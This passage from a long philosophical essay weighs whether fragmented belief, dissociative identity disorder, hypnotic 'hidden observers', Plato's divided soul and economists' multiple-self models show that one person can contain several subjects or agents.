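| Looking for an English word that ends in "mt" | Nothing relevant |

When the answer to a word puzzle comes to you, you seem to learn something, although you already knew the word and its spelling. On Elga and Rayo's account, information you already had becomes available for a new purpose.

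In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo replace the entries in the second column with probabilities. They propose that a rational agent should choose whatever has the highest expected value according to the probabilities for her situation. Suppose a crossword offers ten points for filling in the missing letters of "dreamt" and takes away one point for a wrong answer. While the word is on the solver's mind, she assigns a probability of 0.95 to "dreamt" being an English word. Filling in the letters is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45 points on average. While the word isn't on her mind, the probability in that row might be 0.05. Filling in the letters is then worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45 points on average, so she does better to leave the puzzle blank. Each choice is reasonable given the information available to her at the time, though she is one solver who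 knows the word throughout.

To predict what a fragmented person will do, one has to know which belief guides which task, and a list of the person's beliefs leaves this out, even if it includes the ones that conflict. Elga and Rayo give the example of two witnesses to a crime. The first always picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man with no beard. The second does the reverse. Both believe that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't, so a list of beliefs would be the same for both, even though they behave differently.

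Elga and Rayo treat a split-brain patient in the same way. In their example, the patient says he saw a shovel, but hands over a toy chicken when asked for an object like the one he saw. An access table for him would have one row for speech and another for choosing a toy. This coherently describes one fragmented agent, so the difference between what he says and what he does can't by itself prove that there are two agents. But one could also give each row to a different agent and predict the same behaviour. Elga and Rayo designed the tables to be neutral about the mechanisms that make information available, so we can't use the tables to determine whether those mechanisms belong to one agent or two.

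### Do fragments explain anything?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it should explain. He first argues that fragments don't match the memory systems psychologists recognize, such as separate systems for facts about animals and facts about tools. Whether you remember something depends on recent use, practice and cues, and these vary within a single system. A picture of an octopus may remind you of what you know about octopuses but nothing about spiders, so your beliefs about the two could conflict without your ever recalling them together. Those beliefs would have to belong to different fragments even if they were in the same memory system.

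If fragments are only a way of modelling people, Norby thinks, the model is trivial. Its basic law would be that if you believe something, you act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But according to Norby, for a fragment to be active is just for its beliefs to guide what you do. The law then amounts to the claim that when you act as if something is true, you act as if it is true. One could add the conditions that activate each belief, such as particular cues, but then those conditions would provide the whole explanation.

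A defender might instead claim that a believer will act on her belief in some circumstances. Norby replies that people who merely go along with something will also act on it in some circumstances. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may talk for a while as if his tooth were gold, although I know that it isn't.

Elga and Rayo agree that a table with a separate row for every tiny difference in circumstances would just list behaviour, so they require rows broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Jack's table meets this requirement and does more than record what he has done. Because he can get from the name to the apartment but not from the apartment to the name, we can predict that he will correctly deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden and will be stuck if he wants to greet her by name through her door. Elga and Rayo also ascribe a belief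 only when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with it. This helps with the gold tooth, since I will stop talking as if it were gold when the conversation ends.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, defend the view Norby found least promising, that fragments are real. They think we store information in separate structures, and that conflicting beliefs lead to a correction when they are in the same structure but may not when they are in different ones. They can therefore say what a fragment is without mentioning which behaviour it guides.

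Much of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from experiments in which people keep using information after learning that it was wrong. In one, participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth reported that oil paint and gas cylinders were in the room where the fire started, and the next message retracted this. Ten minutes later, 90 per cent of those who had read the correction still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions, such as why there were toxic fumes, though over 90 per cent of the same group could recall the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that the original report and the correction were stored in different fragments, and that questions about causes drew on the fragment containing the report.

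This is one possible explanation, but the participants may have mentioned the paint only because they had no other explanation for the fumes. Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that their own results require fragments either. All the questions about whales concern one topic, so if beliefs are divided into fragments by topic, the conflicting beliefs should be in the same fragment, where Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect people to correct them. If each fragment holds only one statement, fragments explain nothing. Sommer and Lombrozo think it more likely that people's beliefs are inconsistent until something makes them accessible together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that fragments depend on the context in which we learn or recall something, not on its topic, but they would then need to say in advance which contexts share a fragment.

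The dispute matters less for counting subjects than for psychology. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between having two stores and reaching only one at a time, and having one store and reaching only half of it. They admit they have no idea how to tell bad organization from a bad search. We can't count subjects by counting stores if we can't tell whether a person has one store or two.

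### What would make a hidden store a subject

Egan asks how fragmented a single subject can be. He can imagine clear cases of two subjects, such as one agent who controls a body by day and another who controls it by night, but he doesn't think it's easy to say where the boundary lies. We could approach the question by starting with information that plainly has no subject of its own, such as stored grammar, and asking what we would have to add to get a second subject.

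A separate thinker's information would probably have to combine freely with other information in inference, which Stich's subdoxastic states cannot do. But this isn't enough, because Lewis could reason freely with either of his maps and was still one thinker. His two fragments also shared nearly everything else, including his language, memories and plans, and they ceased to be separate once he noticed the conflict. A second thinker would need a store of information whose contents interact widely with one another but hardly at all with the person's other beliefs. Schechter's criterion of direct interaction is meant to measure this kind of separation. Separation comes in degrees, so how much is enough is open to dispute.

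P.S.'s information about the flames served her own wish for a safe home, so it looks like part of her mind. The store would look more like another agent if it also had goals she didn't share. But a smoker who wants both to smoke and to quit has conflicting goals without being two agents, so different goals would suggest a second agent only if the store were already fairly separate from the rest of her mind. It's also unclear whether a subject must have goals, since we can at least imagine a creature that feels warmth and wants nothing.

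Control of action is less helpful for identifying subjects than it seems. The information that guides D.F.'s hand controls an action, and nobody thinks that it is a subject. Someone who is completely paralysed controls no actions but can still be a subject. Action matters mainly as evidence, because a hidden thinker that never affected the body's behaviour would be almost impossible to detect. Flexible actions, such as choosing a key from several pictures after reading a word, are better evidence than gripping an object well.

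A subject doesn't need a view of itself, though a second person in Baker's sense would. Even if the store had such a view, we would have to ask whom its thoughts were about, since according to Schechter each hemisphere's "I" refers to the whole patient.

A store without experience could have everything else on this list and still be merely minded. Philosophers disagree about whether it could even have beliefs. Smithies, in a blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, accepts Stich's distinction but thinks that inferential integration is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. He argues that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it consciously when you consider the question. Suppose your stored rule of grammar could combine with your beliefs and lead you to conclude that Chomsky was mistaken, even though you weren't disposed to judge that the rule holds. Smithies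 thinks that your conclusion would be irrational, and infers that the stored rule isn't a belief.

If he is right, a store that could never give rise to conscious judgements would contain no beliefs, and the argument from inaccessible knowledge would have to bring in experience from the start. But his example only shows that the rule isn't one of your beliefs. If a hidden store could draw the inference and had conscious judgements of its own, the rule might be one of its beliefs, even though you aren't disposed to judge that it holds.

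Finally, even if P.S. did have some experience of the flames, perhaps a vague unease she couldn't explain, it would still be natural to say that the unease was hers. To show that it belonged to someone else, one would have to establish both a break in phenomenal unity and the unity thesis, and her failure to mention the fire establishes neither.

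## Separate memories and dissociative identity

P.S. failed to report one feature of one drawing, but someone who couldn't remember half of her life would have a far larger gap. John Locke thought such a gap could make one human being into two persons. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he imagines two consciousnesses that act through one body, one always by day and the other by night, with no communication between them. He concludes that the day-man and the night-man would be as distinct as Socrates and Plato.

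Locke uses "man" for the living human being, and there is only one of those here. A person, for him, is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. He holds that a person extends into the past exactly as far as its consciousness does. If you can still be conscious of having done something, you are the person who did it. If you have irrecoverably lost the memory, a different person did it, although the same man did. Souls make no difference to the argument, so Locke would still count two persons even if one soul lost and regained its memories every day and night.

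The conclusion matters to Locke because he thinks only the person who did something deserves to suffer for it. Punishing Socrates awake for what only Socrates asleep thought would be like punishing one twin for what the other did. Courts punish people for things they did when drunk and can't remember, but Locke thinks this is because nobody can prove they have forgotten.

Permanent amnesia is a problem for Locke's premise. H.M., who could form almost no new memories after his operation in 1953, still remembered much of his earlier life. By Locke's premise, H.M. on Monday and H.M. on Tuesday were each the same person as the young man of 1950, but not the same person as each other. That is impossible, because if both are the young man, they are the same person. Thomas Reid raised an objection of this form in the eighteenth century. A follower of Locke can answer that an indirect connection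 is enough, and that H.M. is one person because all his later days connect to the same youth. But then the day-man and the night-man are also one person if they remember the same childhood.

### Dissociative identity disorder

The real cases closest to Locke's are people with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. Bachrach and Huntjens (2025), in *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*, summarize the standard psychiatric definition as two or more distinct identity states, with disruptions of memory, behaviour and the sense of self. Patients often report gaps in memory that go beyond normal forgetting. According to the American diagnostic manual, an estimated 1.5 per cent of American adults have the disorder in any one year.

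In *Speaking for Our Selves* (1989), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and the philosopher Daniel Dennett describe a typical patient, Mary, whom they partly reconstructed from several cases. She is depressed and finds clothes in her closet that she doesn't remember buying. Under hypnosis she becomes flirtatious, says her name is Sally, and calls Mary a wimp. Over the next year her doctor meets Hatey, who is angry, and Peggy, who is young and compliant. Each of these "alters" has her own memories and claims to know most of what happens to Mary, while Mary says she knows of them only from what others tell her.

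Clinicians disagree about where alters come from. On the trauma model, a child copes with severe abuse by dividing her memories and feelings among separate parts. On the sociocognitive model, films, books and suggestive therapists lead a distressed person to think of herself as several people. Humphrey and Dennett found little independent evidence that patients had multiple selves before treatment. But they don't think this makes the condition unreal, since a woman who now lives as several selves does so regardless of the cause.

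Humphrey and Dennett's conclusion depends on what they think a self is. They compare the brain to a country in which many agencies work without central supervision, and a self to the head of state who speaks for it. Most people settle on one such "Head of Mind". In a patient like Mary, rival candidates keep ousting one another, and each plays down what happened under the others. Humphrey and Dennett say we can have as good grounds for assigning several selves to such a patient as for assigning one to anybody else. However, a self in this sense is a spokesman and need not be a separate subject of experience, just as a country remains one country when its president changes. Humphrey and Dennett themselves remark that alters must generally know that they are not people.

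The philosopher Stephen Braude regards alters as distinct centres of self-awareness, each of which takes certain experiences to be its own and not the others'. But he also argues for a deeper unity beneath them, because they share so many basic abilities and their division of labour looks like one person's way of coping. So although he is the best-known defender of several selves, he doesn't think the patient is several people in one body.

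Kennett and Matthews, in *Delusion, dissociation and identity*, hold that patients with dissociative identity disorder are single persons with a severe mental disorder. They compare the experience of switching between identities to certain delusions, and argue that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks a patient is several persons. A philosopher interviewed by the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2016) also thinks there is only one subject, who assigns some of her mental states to separate selves to hide her ambivalence from herself. The philosopher compares this to a teacher setting aside a morning quarrel to teach a class, except that the teacher can easily think about the quarrel again afterwards.

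The choice between these views matters in court. Kennett and Matthews (2002), in *Identity, control and responsibility*, note that some defendants with the disorder have won acquittals. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Stephen Behnke would excuse such a defendant only if she was insane at the time of the act. If Mary is one person, she can't defend herself just by saying that Sally did it, but she might still argue that she had lost control of her actions.

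Bayne denies that the disorder breaks phenomenal unity. His unity thesis is about experiences at a single time, so it doesn't conflict with Mary's ignorance of what Sally did last night. The disorder would threaten the thesis only if Sally had experiences of her own while Mary was in control, and if both belonged to one subject.

### Testing the amnesia

In 1989 Humphrey and Dennett wrote that memory tests had indicated genuine amnesia between identities. Later experiments, many of them by the Dutch psychologist Rafaële Huntjens and her colleagues, have undermined that claim. In one, a patient learned a list of words, switched to an identity that reported amnesia for it, and learned a second list from the same categories. When she tried to recall the second list, she also produced words from the first. Two hours later the supposedly amnesic identity recognized words from the first list.

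Huntjens, Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder*, gave 22 patients a multiple-choice test. The patients chose wrong answers more often than someone who remembered nothing would by chance, and so did people told to fake amnesia. Avoiding the right answer that reliably requires some knowledge of it. But the two groups preferred different kinds of wrong answer, so the researchers did not conclude that the patients were carefully pretending. They suggested instead that patients have false beliefs about their own memories.

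Someone who believes the amnesia is real could object that word lists are too impersonal to test it, so *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally, 2012) used details of the patients' own lives. Each patient chose one identity that remembered a traumatic past and one that didn't, and answered questions as each of them about things like hobbies and favourite foods. Two weeks later the amnesic identity took a concealed-information test, which looks for signs that a person recognizes something she denies knowing. She memorized three unrelated words, then pressed "yes" whenever one of them appeared on a screen and "no" for everything else, as fast as she could. The other words included her own details, the other identity's details and irrelevant words. A familiar personal detail catches a person's attention and slows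 the "no", so the other identity's details should slow her only if she recognizes them.

Eleven women with the disorder took part. One found switching too strenuous and another did not report amnesia for the details, which left nine. The researchers compared them with 27 healthy women and 23 amateur actresses who simulated the disorder. The healthy women had no second identity, so they saw extra irrelevant words instead. The average times in milliseconds were as follows.

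| Group | Irrelevant words | Other identity's details | Own details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 461 | 487 | 491 |
| Simulators | 471 | 497 | 525 |
| Healthy women | 449 | 452 | 480 |

The patients took about 26 milliseconds longer to reject the other identity's details than to reject irrelevant words (p ≈ 0.02). Huntjens and colleagues conclude that information had passed between the identities. The evidence is weak, because the study had only nine patients and their slower responses to their own details, which should have confirmed that the test worked, were not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

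Some researchers think that amnesic identities keep unconscious traces of one another's memories. Huntjens and colleagues reply that unconscious memory should have made the other identity's details seem somewhat familiar, yet patients didn't rate them significantly more personally relevant than irrelevant words. The average ratings on a nine-point scale were 3.7 for the details and 2.6 for the irrelevant words, and in so small a group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a vague familiarity.

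Rosemary Marsh led two later studies with Huntjens as a co-author. In *Transfer of episodic self-referential memory across amnesic identities in dissociative identity disorder* (2018), 19 patients heard a story about embarrassing events and were asked to imagine the events happening to them. They then took a test that uses reaction times to infer whether people treat an event as part of their own past. The results indicated that information had again passed to an identity that denied knowing it.

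Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, directly tested whether one identity could recognize what another had heard or done. One identity heard a story about being at home and another heard one about a walk in a park, or the other way round. About 45 minutes later, the identity that had heard the first story tried to pick out sentences from both. The twelve patients in the final analysis recognized 67 per cent of the sentences from that identity's own story and 35 per cent of those from the other's. Simulators recognized 1 per cent of the sentences from the second story, people who had never heard it recognized 2 per cent, and people who had openly heard both stories recognized 88 per cent. The pattern was similar when the identities did tasks such as tracing a dog or folding paper instead of listening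 to stories.

The patients in this study therefore remembered more than they claimed but less than ordinary people. *Correction* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2026) keeps the average of 35 per cent but raises the standard deviation from 18 to 36 percentage points. With a spread that wide, some patients probably recognized most of the other identity's story and others almost none, so the average could hide a few patients with nearly complete amnesia.

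Marsh and colleagues favour an explanation that Huntjens proposed. If a patient believes she can't remember what another identity did, she may never search for the memory, or may not accept it as hers when it comes to mind. This would explain why she does worse on tests of deliberate recall than on tests that measure memory indirectly.

Supporters of the trauma model have answered with brain scans, and some claim to have found a biological marker of dissociative amnesia. Bachrach and Huntjens object that this research measured amnesia by questionnaire, not by memory tests. The objection is fair, though Huntjens is a party to the dispute. Other studies compare brain scans of patients with those of people who act out the disorder. *Functional Neuroimaging in Dissociative Disorders*, a review, includes one such study of 11 patients and 18 healthy women who simulated different identities. Differences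 between the groups would be evidence that patients aren't merely acting, but they wouldn't tell us how many subjects a patient contains, since one person's brain also works differently when she is terrified and when she is calm.

### What shared memories imply

Locke's day-man and night-man count as two because neither can be conscious of what the other has done. If Mary and Sally can draw on each other's memories, they don't meet his condition, even if they sincerely deny it. They also fit poorly with Schechter's criterion, on which the states of separate thinkers affect one another only through action and perception. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers gave the tested identity a few hints about the other's story before the recognition test, such as asking whether she remembered feeding ducks. But people who had never heard that story got similar hints and recognized almost none of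 its sentences. So most of what the patients recognized seems to have reached the tested identity within the brain, as it would within one mind.

Shared memory doesn't prove that there is only one subject, because two subjects might use one memory store. Someone who believes there are several subjects could also say that in the 2012 test the other identity was awake, saw her own favourite food on the screen and delayed the hand's response. The patients reported no such interference, but their reports are weak evidence if an identity doesn't know what the others are doing. Still, one person with false beliefs about her memory would show the same delay, so the delay gives us no reason to add a second subject.

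Even complete amnesia between identities wouldn't have proved that there were two subjects. The amnesic patient H.M. had no memory of the previous day's practice, but nobody thinks that someone else had done it.

### The hidden observer

To find out whether one identity is awake while another speaks, researchers would need a way to question it. In the 1970s Ernest Hilgard, a psychologist at Stanford University, thought hypnosis might let him question a hidden part of the mind. He suggested to highly hypnotizable volunteers that they would feel no pain, then had them hold an arm in ice water. They said it hardly hurt. He had also suggested that a hidden part of them might know what was really happening, and when he addressed this part, about half the volunteers reported much more pain, in speech or by pressing keys. Hilgard called the part the "hidden observer", though he warned against treating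 it as a second personality.

In 1980 Nicholas Spanos and E. C. Hewitt varied the instructions, leading some volunteers to expect that the hidden part would be more aware of the pain and others that it would be less aware. The hidden part reported more pain in the first group and less in the second. If a separate subject had been feeling the pain all along, the hypnotist's description of it shouldn't have reversed its reports. Hilgard's defenders can reply that hypnosis works by suggestion, so we should expect suggestion to affect these reports, and some may still be accurate. That is possible, but then we can't tell which reports are accurate and which only follow the suggestion.

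Even an accurate report wouldn't require a second subject. The volunteer might have felt the pain herself and denied it because denial fitted the suggestion, or she might have paid it little attention until the hypnotist asked again. Reports would be better evidence if the volunteer couldn't have got their content from the instructions. For example, the experimenter could change the water's temperature at random, and the volunteer's free hand might accurately signal every change while she kept saying that she felt nothing. Even then, a sceptic could say that the hand was responding to unconscious information, as D.F.'s hand did when she posted the card.

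### Taking turns or awake together

Someone who says that Mary and Sally are two subjects may mean that they take turns, or that both are conscious at once. If they only take turns, the body contains at most one subject at a time, and all the experiences in it at any moment may be unified. Locke's case is of this kind, and so is Humphrey and Dennett's model, in which one Head of Mind replaces another.

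To show that Mary and Sally take turns as different subjects, one would need evidence of deep breaks in memory and character, and an argument that such breaks end one subject and begin another. The memory experiments provide some of the evidence, though the breaks look shallower than patients believe. The experiments can't show that a break in memory starts a new subject, and H.M.'s case makes it hard to see what could. If one subject can survive his amnesia, it can presumably survive a partial amnesia that comes and goes. Changes of character don't seem to be enough either, since people with severe mood disorders can change just as much.

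To show that Mary and Sally are conscious at the same time, one would need evidence that Sally has experiences while Mary is in control. Patients do report such experiences. Humphrey and Dennett mention that the identity in control may hear others talking in the background, and Sally may later describe having watched Mary. But one person can imagine voices, and Sally may only be recalling Mary's afternoon after she takes over and interpreting it as something she watched.

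Stronger evidence would require testing both identities at once. An experimenter might ask Mary to talk about one story while Sally answered unpredictable questions about another in writing. If both did well but neither could use what the other was told, the patient would resemble a split-brain patient whose hands choose different pictures, and the arguments that infer a second stream and a second subject from failed access would apply to her too. If each could easily use what the other was told, we would have little reason to think there were two streams or two subjects.

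Huntjens and colleagues selected patients who could do the memory tasks without interference from other identities, and Marsh and colleagues dropped three patients from the story experiment because a third identity interfered. These choices were sensible in studies of memory, but they excluded the patients who would be most useful for finding out whether two identities can be conscious at once.

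## Conflicting goals and multiple-self models

The smoker who throws her cigarettes away at night and buys more in the morning remembers doing both and can explain each decision. Yet she seems to be working against herself, and philosophers and economists have often described people like her as if they contained several agents, each pursuing its own goals based on its own beliefs. An agent need not be a subject of experience, so even if this description is literally true, she could contain several agents without containing several subjects. Most of the arguments for the description support a weaker claim than the literal one.

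### Plato's thirsty man

The best-known early argument is in Book IV of the *Republic*, where Plato has Socrates argue that the soul has parts:

1. One thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites.
3. Some thirsty people refuse to drink.
4. So whatever makes them want the drink is different from whatever makes them refuse it.

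Socrates defends the first step against apparent exceptions. A man who stands still and waves his hands is both at rest and in motion, but one part of him rests while another moves. An archer pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls it closer with the other.

Socrates also insists that thirst is a desire for drink, not for good drink. A man who learns that the water would harm him stays thirsty but refuses to drink. If thirst included the judgement that drinking would be good, he might stop being thirsty instead. The refusal must therefore come from something other than thirst. Socrates traces it to calculation, and names the two parts the rational and the appetitive.

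Socrates adds a third part, anger or "spirit", because of a story about a man called Leontius. Leontius noticed some corpses at the place of execution, wanted to look at them and was disgusted with himself. He covered his face for a while, then ran up and told his eyes to take their fill. Since Leontius's anger opposed his desire, Socrates concludes that anger and desire belong to different parts. He thinks anger can't belong to reason either, because small children are full of rage long before they can reason.

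The second step is the weakest. The thirsty man wants to drink and also wants not to drink. He can't satisfy both desires, but he can have both without contradiction, because wanting not to drink is different from not wanting to drink. Price (2008), in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, considers this objection and suggests that Plato thought of desire as a kind of motion in the soul, so that the man would have to move towards the water and away from it at once. Someone who doesn't think of desire this way has no need to divide the man into parts.

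The argument may also prove too much. Price discusses an example from Hendrik Lorenz, another interpreter of Plato, in which someone wants to smoke but finds the walk to the tobacconist a chore. The desire to smoke and the reluctance to walk both seem to belong to appetite, so by the same reasoning appetite should have parts too. Price's best answer on Plato's behalf is that a smoker who doesn't feel like walking has no appetite for the walk. But then something must still explain why he goes.

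Even if the argument works, it shows only that two things in the soul explain two impulses. To treat them as agents, we must also say that appetite itself is thirsty and reason itself forbids the drink, and Socrates' principle doesn't require this. We can avoid the contradiction by naming two subjects (the man's hands move and his head rests) or by qualifying what we say of one subject (the man moves with respect to his hands and rests with respect to his head). Christopher Bobonich prefers the first method and takes each part of the soul to be the ultimate subject of its own desires. Lorenz agrees that the parts have the desires, but thinks the person has them too, derivatively. Price argues that the passage doesn't settle the matter. He is sure that the parts are agencies, forces that impel or inhibit action, but doubts that they are agents.

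Price's main reason for denying that the parts of the soul are separate subjects is that they are open to one another. Appetite can't hide its wishes from reason, and all three parts share what the person perceives. If they were separate subjects, we would expect a person's mental life to be like that of conjoined triplets, but the thirsty man feels his thirst together with his determination not to drink. Price allows that some mechanism might copy each part's contents into the others, but he asks what we would gain by positing several subjects whose states interact just as if they belonged to one. On his reading, when I am thirsty, a part of my soul contains the thirst, but I am the one who has it.

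*Republic* scholars also disagree about how much appetite can think. *Agency in Plato's Republic* argues that it can work out means to its ends and form a conception of its own good. Plato gives this some support when he calls appetite the money-loving part because money buys what it craves. But one person can work out the means to several competing goals. Appetite would look more like a second agent if it reasoned from information that reason didn't have, and nothing in the thirsty man's case suggests that it does.

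### Davidson's divided mind

Plato divides the soul because it contains conflict, but anyone facing a hard decision has reasons on both sides. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that only irrational conflict calls for a divided mind. He explains why in his 1982 essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (collected in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004), using an example adapted from Freud.

In an example from Davidson, a man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he realizes that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. He thinks that, all things considered, this isn't worth the time and trouble, but he does it anyway. This is weakness of will, which means acting intentionally against one's own best judgement.

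We normally explain an intentional action by the desire and belief that both caused it and made it seem reasonable to the agent. We can explain the man's return this way, because he wanted to protect other walkers. But that desire doesn't explain why he failed to act on his judgement that going home was better. His return was an intentional action, so we can't explain the failure by saying that an alien force overcame him.

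Davidson assumes that the man accepts a principle that one should act on one's best judgement, since otherwise he would not be inconsistent by his own standards. The desire to move the branch gives the man a reason to go back, which he weighs and finds insufficient. The desire is also a mental cause of his ignoring the principle, but not a reason for ignoring it.

One person's mental state often causes another person to think or act in some way without being their reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower so that you will come into my garden, my wish causes you to come, but it isn't your reason for coming. Davidson suggests that something similar happens within one person. He divides the mind into structures of beliefs, desires and expectations, each more consistent than the whole mind. He draws a boundary wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.

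These structures can share members, and Davidson describes them as "overlapping territories". In another of his examples, a young man believes he has shapely calves only because he wishes he had. His wish is no evidence for the belief, so a boundary runs between them. But the same wish could be a good reason for him to take up cycling, and in that role it would belong with the rest of his plans. We therefore can't assign the wish to one of two rival agents, and Davidson says explicitly that his divisions don't require a little agent in each.

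One can object that the divisions explain nothing. Davidson fully describes the man's weakness of will before he mentions them, and a desire could presumably make someone neglect a principle without any boundary between the two. If "boundary" just means that the desire causes the neglect without justifying it, the term adds no explanation, much as Norby complains that fragments of belief only redescribe behaviour. Davidson would answer that each side has a supporting network of other attitudes. This is plausible for a long-standing conflict but less so for a passing wish about one's calves.

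Another part of his philosophy counts against little agents. He thinks we can attribute a belief to someone only if we also attribute many others, mostly true and consistent. To think that a piece of ice is melting, for example, you need many true beliefs about ice and water. A division that contained only a craving and a couple of beliefs about cigarettes couldn't have those beliefs without drawing on the person's general knowledge. To be an independent agent, it would need a large and coherent body of beliefs of its own.

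Davidson notes that the man in the park might also realize that his return is absurd and know why he is making it. Unlike a split-brain patient who has seen two words, he can report both sides of his conflict together and reason about them, so there is no failure of access unity from which to infer a second subject.

### Schelling's rival selves

The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people often deal with their own future behaviour as they would with an opponent. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he distinguishes this from ordinary changes of mood. A hotel guest who knows he will want to watch a film tonight usually asks for a room with a television. But if he wishes he wouldn't want to, he asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

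Schelling thinks that ordinarily it is as if a timeless manager treated a person's momentary selves even-handedly. In other cases he finds no manager, only temporary selves who take turns in command and have strong preferences about what happens when another is in charge. The strength of his claims varies. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), he says that smokers behave like two people continually competing for control, and in *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) he suggests that anything as complicated as a brain should be able to represent more than one "person". By 1982 he claims only that people act as if there were two selves, and declines to say whether there really are.

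His caution seems right. One person may simply lack a settled way of ranking their changing preferences, so the absence of a referee doesn't show that the preferences belong to different players. Schelling's selves also control the body one at a time. Partisan Review (1984), reviewing his work, remarks that they can't negotiate because they are never present together. Like dissociated identities that only take turns, they would never be two agents at once.

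His example of Captain Ahab, from a film of *Moby Dick*, shows what a literal reading would imply. After Ahab loses his leg, three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith burns the stump with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab understands what is at stake, but begs them to stop. Later he shows no resentment. If the Ahab who begged were a different agent from the Ahab who recovered, the sailors would have tortured one man for the benefit of another, and the second man's forgiveness would hardly excuse them. Most people think the sailors did right, which suggests that most people see Ahab as one man with conflicting wishes.

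The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin turned this conflict into a formal model, published in its final form in 1981. The model includes a "doer" who considers only the present (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences 2017) and a "planner" who cares about the whole of the person's life. In an earlier version, *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977), Thaler and Shefrin compare a person to an organization so that they can use the economic theory of how one party gets another to act on its behalf. The comparison helps explain why people pay for restrictions on themselves, such as savings accounts that lock their money away. But the planner and the doer are two ways in which one person evaluates her options, so they can't leave her and go on existing, as managers and workers can when they leave a company.

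### A preference reversal

One agent with one way of evaluating options can behave as Schelling describes. Suppose a woman values money she gets today at its full amount and money she gets on any later day, whether tomorrow or next year, at 70% of its amount. Economists call this extra weight on the present "present bias".

| Choice | Value of the smaller sum | Value of the larger sum | What she prefers |
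|---|---|---|---|
| 100 today or 120 tomorrow | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 100 today |
| 100 in 30 days or 120 in 31 days | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 120 in 31 days |

Today she plans to wait for the 120 that will arrive in 31 days. On day 30, she can choose between 100 now and 120 tomorrow, and she takes the 100. If she foresees this, she has a reason to bind herself. Today she values waiting at 14 more than giving in, so she would pay up to 14 now for a device that made her wait, much as Schelling's hotel guest would pay to have the television disconnected.

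In the standard economic model, people discount the future at a constant rate, so this reversal can't happen. *Procrastination Talk* (2014) explains that someone who prefers 10 units of satisfaction now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 weeks. The reversal shows that the woman doesn't fit the standard model, but it gives us no reason to think there are two of her, because she uses the same valuation rule throughout and only the date changes.

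Someone could reply that "self" in these models just means a person on a given day, with the preferences she has that day. This usage is harmless, but it gives the woman about 365 selves a year, all with the same memories, beliefs and valuation rule. We should not expect the number of selves counted this way to match the number of subjects in her.

### Bargaining with one's future choices

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks that the value of a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, steeply at first and then more gradually. This also produces preference reversals. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) treats the self as a population whose successive members bargain with each other. They can't meet, so they bargain by setting precedents. If I smoke today, I will have less reason to expect that I will abstain tomorrow.

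A precedent might help the woman wait. Suppose, using the figures above, that she will face the choice between 100 at once and 120 a day later on three occasions, beginning today, and that she expects her later choices to match today's. Taking the 100 every time is worth 100 + 70 + 70 = 240 to her today. Waiting every time is worth 84 + 84 + 84 = 252, so she waits, although she would take the 100 if she considered today's choice alone. With only two occasions, the totals are 170 and 168, so she takes the 100.

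This works only if she believes that her present choice is a guide to her later ones. Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) explains why she could believe this. People remember what they did better than they remember why, so they judge their own willpower by their past actions. A single lapse can then damage their confidence in themselves and make later restraint harder, which can make a rule such as "I don't smoke" worth keeping.

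On this explanation, the "bargaining" is one person predicting her own behaviour from her past behaviour. It depends on shared memory, since she can't be discouraged by yesterday's cigarette if she doesn't know she smoked it. It also depends on her caring about what happens to her later, as people ordinarily do. *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* adds that an intention must be stable to prevail for any significant time. A series of selves that kept such intentions would behave very much like a single agent with a plan.

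### A game for two that one player can play

Economists who talk of two selves have also shown that such talk can be optional. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine 2006) describes a game between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, one for each period. All the selves have the same preferences about the present, but the short-run selves don't care about the future.

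In each period, the long-run self first chooses how much self-control to exert. Exerting it changes what the short-run self will find most attractive but makes both selves worse off for the moment. The short-run self, the only one that acts on the outside world, then does whatever it likes best.

Fudenberg and Levine assume that exerting self-control always reduces present satisfaction, and that enough of it can make the short-run self prefer any available action. Two technical assumptions ensure that small changes have small effects and that the long-run self can break ties with almost no loss of satisfaction. Let u(a) be the satisfaction an action a would bring now without any self-control. The cost of self-control for a, written C(a), is the smallest loss of satisfaction that would make the short-run self choose a. If it would choose a anyway, C(a) is zero.

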